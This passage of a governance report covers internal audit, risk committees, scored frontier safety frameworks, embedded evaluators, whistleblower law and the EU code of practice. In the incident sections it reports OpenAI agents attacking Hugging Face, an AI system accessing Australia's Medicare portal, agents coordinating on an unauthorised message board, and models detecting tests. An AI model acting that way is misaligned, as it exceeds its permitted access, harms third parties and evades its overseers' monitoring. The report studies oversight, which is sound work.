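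In March, the auditors check whether the company has followed its frontier safety framework. They read the records and interview staff instead of relying on the signed form, because pausing is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to judge the safeguards good enough. They also hire outside hackers to look for ways to steal the model. The head of audit tells the audit committee that the company completed every step, but that the security team had one day to comment on the safeguards and used it to ask for more time. The directors then have to decide how to respond.

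Schuett also suggests auditors with the right skills could test a model for deception themselves. Specialists from elsewhere could run the test instead to keep the auditors independent, and the auditors could check whether managers acted on the results.

Auditors also need to coordinate with everyone else who reports to the board. Directors might receive separate papers from compliance, security, an outside testing group and the auditors, each with its own definition of "high risk". Schuett warns that this leads to "assurance fatigue" and unnoticed gaps. He recommends shared terms and, where possible, a single combined report. A combined report needs careful editing, though, because it is easy to leave out one of two conflicting opinions.

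### The limits of internal audit

Internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the company, since a rushed product can be expensive. Developers now release models every few weeks, so auditors couldn't examine each one for that long. They would have to audit only a few releases, or audit the process that all of them go through.

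Senior managers can also influence internal auditors informally, even when the auditors report directly to the board. An auditor who criticises the head of research, for example, may later need his help. Schuett concludes that outside auditors and testers are an important complement. Outside testers such as METR examine what a model can do, while internal auditors check whether the company handles its risks properly. Each may miss what the other finds, such as a warning that managers ignored last year or the current model's ability to write a computer virus.

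The auditors may not be good enough. Few people know both auditing and AI, so Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Even well-trained staff would lack an established method. Accounting rules define what a correct financial statement looks like, but AI safety has no comparable standard, and a method written this year could be out of date by the next.

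The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. One study surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited business units within the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The sample is small, and perceptions can be wrong, especially if an audit reassures people more than it should. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but auditors have long practice in finding the false entries that fraudsters leave in accounts, so these results may not carry over to AI.

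These are reasons to expect less of internal audit, but they hardly justify doing without it. A developer with a few auditors would at least have someone whose job is to notice that a required test never took place. Schuett thinks governments may eventually have to require internal audit, because companies shouldn't assess their own work.

### Committees and risk officers in theory

A risk committee can discuss problems before someone makes a decision, if its members hear about them, whereas auditors mostly find them afterwards. In Campos and colleagues' 2025 risk management framework, a management committee and a chief risk officer monitor the risk owners, internal and external auditors check the system, and the board oversees it. The framework also covers the company's attitude to risk and what it tells the public.

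A risk committee is meant to separate the people who assess a risk from the people who gain by taking it. A product manager who owns a cyber risk decides how to reduce it, but shouldn't be the only person to judge whether the risk has been reduced. Filling the committee with product managers can defeat this purpose, because they have a reason to go easy on each other's projects.

Specialists supported most of these roles before the companies put them in writing. The 2023 expert survey, which Schuett helped run, found support for chief risk officers, board risk committees and internal audit teams. Some respondents worked at AI developers, so the industry knew about these ideas early.

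### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 review of twelve developers' frontier safety frameworks shows how much of this the companies had put into their published policies. Its criteria come from Campos and colleagues' framework and fall under four equally weighted headings: finding, analysing, reducing and governing risks.

A criterion scores 0% if the company doesn't mention it, 10% if it barely does, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one and 75% for a detailed one. Only exceptional texts get 90% or 100%. Saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may". One researcher gave the first scores for governance and another for the rest, and two more checked them for consistency. The researchers read over 100 pages of company policy and published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so a company that disagrees with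 its score can see the reasons for it.

The median score for governance was 20%.

| Company | Governance overall | Risk committee of managers | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
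| Naver | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its risk committee. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, none of whom is responsible for selling or building products. G42 also promises the committee detailed test results at least every six months. Six months is a long time in AI development, so the committee would need to hear urgent results sooner.

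Anthropic scored 75% for its responsible scaling officer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework comes under the company's independent internal audit, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the auditors would assess the AI risks or only check whether staff had followed the procedure.

Outside audits have the same ambiguity. G42 promises one every year. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised one about every year, but only to check whether the company had followed its procedures. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written every required report without assessing whether the reports were correct.

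OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75% for having a set sequence of reports to senior managers and the board on dangerous abilities and safeguards, while xAI and Cohere scored zero. At Amazon, a test result above the critical threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The senior vice president should be told, but also has the most to lose from a delay, so the security officer and the lawyers need to get the same report at the same time.

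OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, its Safety Advisory Group, but only 50% for the group's power to challenge managers, because the company's leaders can decide without it. OpenAI and Korea's Naver were the only companies that scored well for having a board committee responsible for AI risk.

The reviewers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practices of the others. For governance this was 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap under any of the four headings. For risk analysis it was only 39%. A low governance score is harder to excuse, because developers could adopt risk committees and auditors now. Banks and nuclear operators have had them for decades, whereas nobody really knows how to quantify the risk of a new AI model.

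### What the scores miss

A company can score badly while doing well in practice. Amazon and Meta got zero for internal audit, but Schuett's 2022 paper suggests that large technology companies have internal auditors. Amazon's and Meta's auditors may or may not look at AI safety. OpenAI got zero for a risk officer although it had a head of safety systems, because the score depended on whether its framework gave anyone that role.

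The ratings can also overstate how good a company's arrangements are. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety document. A company might also set its thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them, and still score well for having thresholds. SaferAI, the non-profit that developed the ratings, had helped G42 write its framework. The reviewers disclosed this, but G42's second place is weaker evidence of good arrangements because the company had advice from people who knew what a good framework should contain. G42 also develops less capable models than Anthropic or OpenAI, and it is easier to promise strict controls when they rarely get in the way.

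A score can show whether outsiders could tell if a company broke its commitments. If a policy names the committee that approves a release, a journalist or regulator can ask whether that committee met. Google DeepMind made such checks harder in September 2025, when it replaced the names of three councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still be doing the same work, but outsiders cannot hold an unnamed body to account.

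The frameworks have changed a lot since the review. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out the same month. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks but leaves the grading to outside experts. They gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. None of these four had published a framework.

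These letter grades can't be converted into the earlier percentages, because each reviewer decides how to weight the criteria and one grade covers the whole framework. The index therefore doesn't show whether the 20% median for governance has risen, but its recommendations are familiar. The Future of Life Institute tells Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, arrange independent audits and make clear who decides, because outsiders can't tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. It tells OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group would then make decisions rather than give advice, so OpenAI would have to choose its members much more carefully.

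The evidence for these grades ends on 3 June 2026, before the two cases that tested OpenAI's reporting most severely.

### Two incidents that took time to surface

In June, an OpenAI system gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describe the July attack.

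| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI found out that its systems were involved | 20 July | August |
| The other side knew | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 10 September, when OpenAI told the Australian government |
| Delay before OpenAI knew | About a week after the attack ended | Between one and three months |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew of the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Even an excellent chain of reports from engineers to the board won't help if no engineer has noticed anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. An internal auditor would ask who was responsible for watching the agents during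 the test, and whether that person could see the message board.

The Medicare case involved two delays with different causes. OpenAI took at least a month to find out about the access, which suggests a problem with monitoring. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it learned of the access. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the system had reached, and a false alarm to a foreign government would also do harm. But the owner of a health portal can't change passwords or look for stolen records until somebody tells it about the access, and it can do both while the investigation continues.

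OpenAI began giving customers access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after it had learned of the Medicare access and a week before it told Australia. The people who approved Astra's release were judging whether OpenAI could control its systems, so the recent access to a government portal was relevant to their decision, even if the two events were unrelated. The dates don't show whether they knew about it, or when the Foundation's safety committee first heard of either incident.

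A company could shorten the second kind of delay by setting deadlines in advance. Staff who suspect a system has entered somebody else's computers might have a few hours to tell the safety executive and the board's safety committee at the same time. The company might then have two or three days to warn the computers' owner, even if it isn't yet sure what happened. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills in its framework, and a drill could measure the hours between an engineer's first suspicion and a call to a director.

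To shorten the first kind of delay, a company has to record what its agents do and have someone look at the records while a test is running. Deadlines don't shorten it. The safety executive could refuse to let a test start until she knows who will look at the records.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed, among other things, that developers have outside specialists work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

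The idea fills a gap in outside oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders had made only limited checks on whether developers follow their frameworks, and that no standardised external audits existed. A tester who gets a finished model for two weeks can discover some of its capabilities. An evaluator who stays in the company could also learn which tests the staff dropped, how they use the model before its release, and who objected in meetings. In July, such an evaluator could have asked OpenAI, before the test began, how it had isolated its agents.

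In its November reviews of Anthropic, METR had close enough access to challenge the company's private risk report, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence the public saw.

OpenAI's pledge is harder to judge from public evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on the Hugging Face attack in August, before Altman made the promise. They were investigating what had already gone wrong, whereas an embedded evaluator would have to raise doubts about plans that might turn out to be safe, which is a much less welcome job.

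An outside evaluator's contract will probably matter more than who in the company receives the report. In the 2025 review, all twelve developers scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company has good reasons to remove instructions for making a weapon or breaking into its servers from a published report. But it could agree to let an independent referee decide what counts as dangerous. It could also agree that evaluators may always publish their overall conclusion and say how much the company removed.

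Another concern is that outside evaluators may depend financially on the companies they assess. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about this and about evaluators' ties to company management. An evaluator whose organisation gets half its income from one developer might unintentionally write a gentler report. A fund that several developers pay into would reduce that pressure, as long as no single company could withdraw its share after a bad report.

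Embedded evaluators may also come to see things as their hosts do, because they eat lunch with the research team, hear its reasoning every day, and may hope for a job there. Schuett had the same worry about internal auditors, who at least know that their employer's board expects them to be critical. A company could rotate the evaluators every six months, but new ones would need weeks to learn its systems, and it might release another model in that time.

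Evaluators also need to report to someone besides the head of research, who could otherwise ignore their findings. OpenAI could have them report to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Anthropic could choose its board's safety and risk committee, perhaps along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Either company could also let evaluators call a meeting of that committee and require the directors to reply in writing by a deadline.

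## What falls to employees

Evaluators, auditors and directors get much of their information about an AI system from the employees who build it or use it every day. Proposals mostly require these employees to take training, follow the company's rules and report problems. A few would also give them powers, such as refusing a task or calling a halt.

### A clerk and a researcher

Suppose a hospital clerk drafts letters to patients with a chatbot the hospital bought. Under the Japan AI Safety Institute's guidebook, the hospital would write rules for using AI and teach them to everyone, including its directors. The training would cover what staff may type into a chatbot and the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. So the clerk should keep patients' records out of unapproved tools, check every date and dose, and report any the chatbot gets wrong.

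Employees' reports are useful only if somebody collects them. One wrong dose looks like a slip, but the same mistake reported by ten clerks in a week suggests a fault in the system. The institute asks companies to decide in advance what counts as a major incident, such as a misdiagnosis or a leak of information, and to set out how staff report one.

A hospital can give an employee a duty that she can't perform. If she has 200 letters to check in an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. She will approve nearly all of them, and when a bad letter gets through, the hospital's records will show that a person checked it. A rule that a person must check every letter also needs to limit how many letters each person checks in an hour.

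A researcher who trains models for a developer has some of the same duties, but she may be the only person who has seen a problem. Clerks at other hospitals will probably come across the same faulty letters, but only one engineer may be watching when a model behaves strangely during training. She then has to tell a senior colleague something unwelcome on thin evidence. Airlines train people for this. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, they began teaching junior crew members to be more assertive after several fatal accidents in the 1970s. AI developers could copy that training cheaply.

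### Who may stop a training run

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government AGI project, employees could act on safety concerns as well as raise them. An engineer of any rank who suspected an extreme and imminent danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment, could halt the run immediately.

The engineer contacts one designated person, who carries out the pause without asking anyone else. Senior staff take turns in this post, and whoever is on duty stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the engineer might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If those teams find the threat credible, the board and a senior government official hear of it within several more hours. A longer pause needs approval from more senior people, and the board makes the final decision on whether training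 resumes.

The pause is easy to start and hard to prolong, which suits a danger that junior staff see first but can't fully assess. It is also fairly cheap. If a run uses $2 million of computing a day, an hour's pause costs about $83,000, and a hundred false alarms a year would cost $8.3 million. One hour may be too short, though. An engineer who notices something odd in a model's behaviour could need days to explain it, and a manager could restart the run because the engineer's first report was vague.

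Hastings-Woodhouse worries that someone might use the power to pause a training run to sabotage the project. She would instead let staff request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to consider quickly. This is safe only if the danger develops slowly enough for the review, and nobody knows that in advance. Sabotage seems the smaller worry, because a saboteur with access to a training run could do far worse than delay it for an hour.

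An ordinary developer could adopt the same steps, with its safety executive in place of the government official and a few directors on call. Under the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or councils make the main decisions.

### Whether workers use the power to stop

Workers in other industries have long had the power to stop work over a fault or hazard. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line while someone deals with the fault. Many construction and manufacturing companies have stop-work authority programmes, which let workers refuse hazardous work without punishment.

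Workers don't always use this authority. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it when the rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. Hours earlier, the crew had seen abnormal pressure readings in a safety test and accepted a mistaken explanation for them. The New York Times later reported that in a survey from the weeks before the disaster, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal. In aviation, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 crew members of a European airline about times when they had thought they should speak up, and found that they had done so about half the time.

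A written right to stop work isn't enough, because employees may be afraid to use it or may not recognise the danger. Recognising a problem will often be harder for an AI researcher than for a car worker, who can see that a door doesn't fit. An odd line in a log could be a warning or a bug. Researchers are also more likely to use the right if their colleagues often stop work over small matters, because a pause that happens once in five years feels like an accusation. A developer could hold drills and tell its board how many pauses staff called each quarter. If the number is always zero, directors should ask why.

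The legal right to refuse work is narrower than the power to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), in which the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. The case concerned maintenance workers who would not climb onto a wire screen from which a colleague had fallen to his death. They feared for their own safety, whereas an AI researcher would usually fear for the safety of strangers. Even if a court extended the right to her, she could only refuse her own work, and her colleagues could continue.

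### Channels inside the company

An employee who isn't sure enough to stop anything can still report a concern. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer and promised to protect those who did. Complaints about the officer would go to the board, which matters when the officer also helps decide on releases. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let any employee report a possible breach through the company's Raising Concerns Policy.

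Both channels are mainly for reporting violations, but a researcher may think her company followed its policy perfectly and that the policy is too weak. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of dissent from those that must resolve it, and prefers the second kind for technical disputes. Her model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews a dissenting opinion and the dissenter can appeal. Ideally, the panel's members have technical expertise and come from outside the dissenter's chain of command.

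She would also let a surrogate argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels. But anonymity is hard to keep in a small field. If only four people saw a test result, the surrogate's argument may identify the dissenter. A developer would get more from the procedure if it also rewarded people whose reasonable concerns turned out to be mistaken.

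### Contracts that limit speech

In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, risking nearly $2 million in vested shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of leading developers published a letter asking companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", The Hill reported.

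Anthropic's 2025 policy ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. But a company can withdraw such a promise, and the promise doesn't stop it from dismissing someone for another stated reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way her colleagues may become more cautious about raising concerns.

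### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who report dangers at companies that train the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, bars these companies from using contracts to prevent protected disclosures or retaliating against employees who make them.

The law protects only some employees who report dangers, and only for some risks. To qualify, an employee must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could include much of a company's security staff or only a few people on the safety team, and a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

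The risk must be catastrophic, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise from the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, and neither does a cyberattack that a person directs, however large.

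If an OpenAI engineer had warned the state in June that the company's test environment was too weak to contain its agents, the danger, an unsupervised attack on another company, would have been of a kind the law covers. But she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, far more than anyone has reported from the attack on Hugging Face.

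Protection for reporting lawbreaking is much wider, covering any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, including a violation of SB 53 itself. A marketing employee who learns that a large developer has published a materially false statement about its models' catastrophic risks can tell California's Attorney General. The Institute for Law & AI says this lets employees correct such statements for the first time, though only by telling the authorities.

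Large developers must also offer covered staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses, except where a report accuses one of them. Directors can therefore learn about problems without relying on a manager's summary. However, the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report. An employee may use the channel in good faith without "reasonable cause", but she then has no claim under this section of the law if the company punishes her for it.

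An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her without the report. A rule like this could have helped the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed, but SB 53 probably wouldn't cover concerns about child safety in a product. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue). An employee's suit for damages is a bigger threat.

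SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. The law also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

### European and federal protection

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, family members. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It also protects some people who go public, for example those who reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. Its main gap is that it protects only people who report breaches of law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so many safety failures would count as breaches, but a danger that the company has assessed and accepted might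 not.

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Sarbanes–Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report that investors were misled. That could help an employee who believes a listed developer's filings misstate the dangers of its models, but not one who thinks the models are dangerous and the filings are accurate.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill that gap by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this wording for decades, though only to protect government employees, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe. They consider the bill the best proposal so far but see three significant gaps in it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that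 a "specific" danger may be hard to prove because experts disagree so much about AI risks. She mentions a looser test, under which the employee must reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Nobody, in general | Current and former employees, and contractors |
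| Which dangers count | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, by three routes | Those that involve a breach of EU law | Any substantial and specific danger to the public |
| Going public | No explicit protection | Protected in some cases | Mainly protects reports to managers and government |
| Status in November 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill with whistleblower protection. That bill would override some state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI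 Safety Bill* (2026), so employees may want to check whether it would preserve California's protections.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but didn't ask any company to stop. The statement had 1,134 signatures when it was published and more than 1,300 by early August.

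The signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so employees who signed were hardly defying management. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The Decoder reports that the signers disagreed among themselves. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but that share is striking for a statement that a chief executive had signed.

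The letter had little demonstrable effect. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it on 4 August (Gottheimer's office, *STATEMENT*, 2026). When he announced a bill on AI agents in September, he and his co-sponsor cited the Hugging Face attack. A September article in Fortune describes pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic as "partly in response" to employees' concerns, but the wording is loose, and Sam Altman said instead that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

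OpenAI's employees had far more effect in 2023, when they threatened to leave and got Altman reinstated, which the board had the power to do. The 2026 signers made no threat and asked for tools that no single employer could build.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Huamani (2026) dates it to Tuesday 8 September, though Fortune's first report dated it a day earlier.

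Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as publicity for the company, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to do so later. An internal non-compliance channel could have done little with that complaint, since he wasn't alleging a breach, and neither SB 53 nor the EU directive is designed for public warnings about a whole industry.

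The clearest result of the researcher's resignation was that colleagues spoke up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both spoke under their own names while still working there, which is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can criticise the company in public.

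Politicians responded to Coxon's post within about two days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". By 14 September, President Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". But the timing rules out some apparent effects of the post. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) dates Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence to 3 September, five days before the post, and two other leading bills to July. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board the day after the post, probably too soon for the post to have been the cause. Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development four days after the post, but he had already signed the July letter.

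Jan Leike's similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that growing public opposition to data centres had made the audience more receptive. He also notes that repeated exposure can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The number of views is therefore a poor measure of whether Coxon was right, and an employee who resigns hoping for similar attention will probably be disappointed.

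### When AI agents do the work

Employees can report only what they see, and at the leading developers AI agents now do much of the work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage doesn't show how many agents each person supervises, and that number matters more for safety. A researcher who spends two minutes an hour on each of 30 agents has no time left for anything else.

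Reading the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July would take one person about 194 hours at ten seconds each. Eight or nine people working eight-hour shifts could just about have kept up over the three days of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have afforded them. With ten times as many agents, it would need more than 80 readers, and few would stay alert for long.

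Developers will therefore have to rely on samples, automatic monitors and automatic stops. Toyota's cord belongs to a wider principle called *jidoka*, under which machines also stop themselves when something goes wrong. A developer could apply this to agents by cutting off any agent that tries to reach an outside network without permission and requiring a staff member to restart it. She needs time to find out what happened, or she will approve restarts as quickly as the clerk approves letters. Automatic stops also catch only what somebody thought to forbid. Testing may not show what else to forbid because, as Coxon told Axios, models now detect when they are being tested.

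An agent can't lose its job or explain itself to a board, so a person has to answer for what it does. The researcher who starts it should answer for the task she sets and the access she gives it. But if her manager assigns her more agents than she can watch, the manager should answer for that. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no order to trace. Before a test starts, a company can write down who chose the agents' permissions, who is watching them and who can shut them off. The bill that Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September would have a US standards agency write guidelines on tracking agents and monitoring their actions.

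If agents take over the work of fifty engineers, the company loses fifty people who might have noticed a skipped test and reported it. SB 53 protects employees but can't replace them. A developer could make up part of the loss by giving its auditors and safety executive direct access to the agents' logs, so they don't need permission from the team they are checking.

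## What laws and agreements require of company roles

A developer that gives auditors access to its agents' logs can later withdraw it, unless someone outside the company can object. Since 2025 the European Union, three American states and the White House have produced rules or promises that affect who does what inside a developer. Most of them call for a document, a committee or an outside check, and hardly any put a particular person in charge.

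### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, because a failure in one could do harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety chapter. Companies don't have to sign the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

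The eighth commitment in the safety chapter divides responsibility for "systemic risk", the Act's name for this large-scale harm, into four parts that closely follow the three lines model. Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another independent body. Ownership goes to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as training and releasing models, and they pass parts of it down to the managers of particular products or research fields. Support and monitoring goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who helps the owners and checks on them. Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the overseers whether the whole system is good enough.

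A company that fills all four roles in this way can presume that it has met this part of the code. Smaller companies can give the oversight to a single director. Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

The strictest condition is that the executive who monitors the risk must not also run research or product development. Anthropic signed the code in 2025. If Jared Kaplan is still both its chief science officer and its responsible scaling officer, he can own the risk but can't monitor it, so Anthropic would need another executive for that. OpenAI also signed, and its head of safety systems reports to a vice president who likewise oversees both research and safety. Either company may have assigned the monitoring to someone it hasn't publicly named.

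Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company may depart from the code, but it then has to persuade the Commission that its own arrangements are as good. If a model's provider breaks the Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Act has no penalty for the executive who was responsible.

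Once a separate rule in the Act takes effect, deployers of high-risk AI, such as systems that rank job applicants, will have to assign people with the right competence, training and authority to oversee each system. A retailer using such a system would need to designate particular recruiters who are allowed to overrule its ranking. No other AI rule covered here sets requirements for roles this far down a company's hierarchy.

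### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 have much in common. All three place the heaviest duties on companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out.

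SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to describe the internal governance practices that will put it into effect, but it doesn't require the developer to create any specific post. A developer could probably comply by writing that the CEO decides alone, as long as the CEO did so in practice.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to designate senior staff to be responsible for compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar requirement. The final RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the lighter approach that California enacted.

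Reporting deadlines indirectly require companies to have someone on duty who can recognise an incident and has the authority to report it without waiting for the next management meeting. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's limit is 72 hours.

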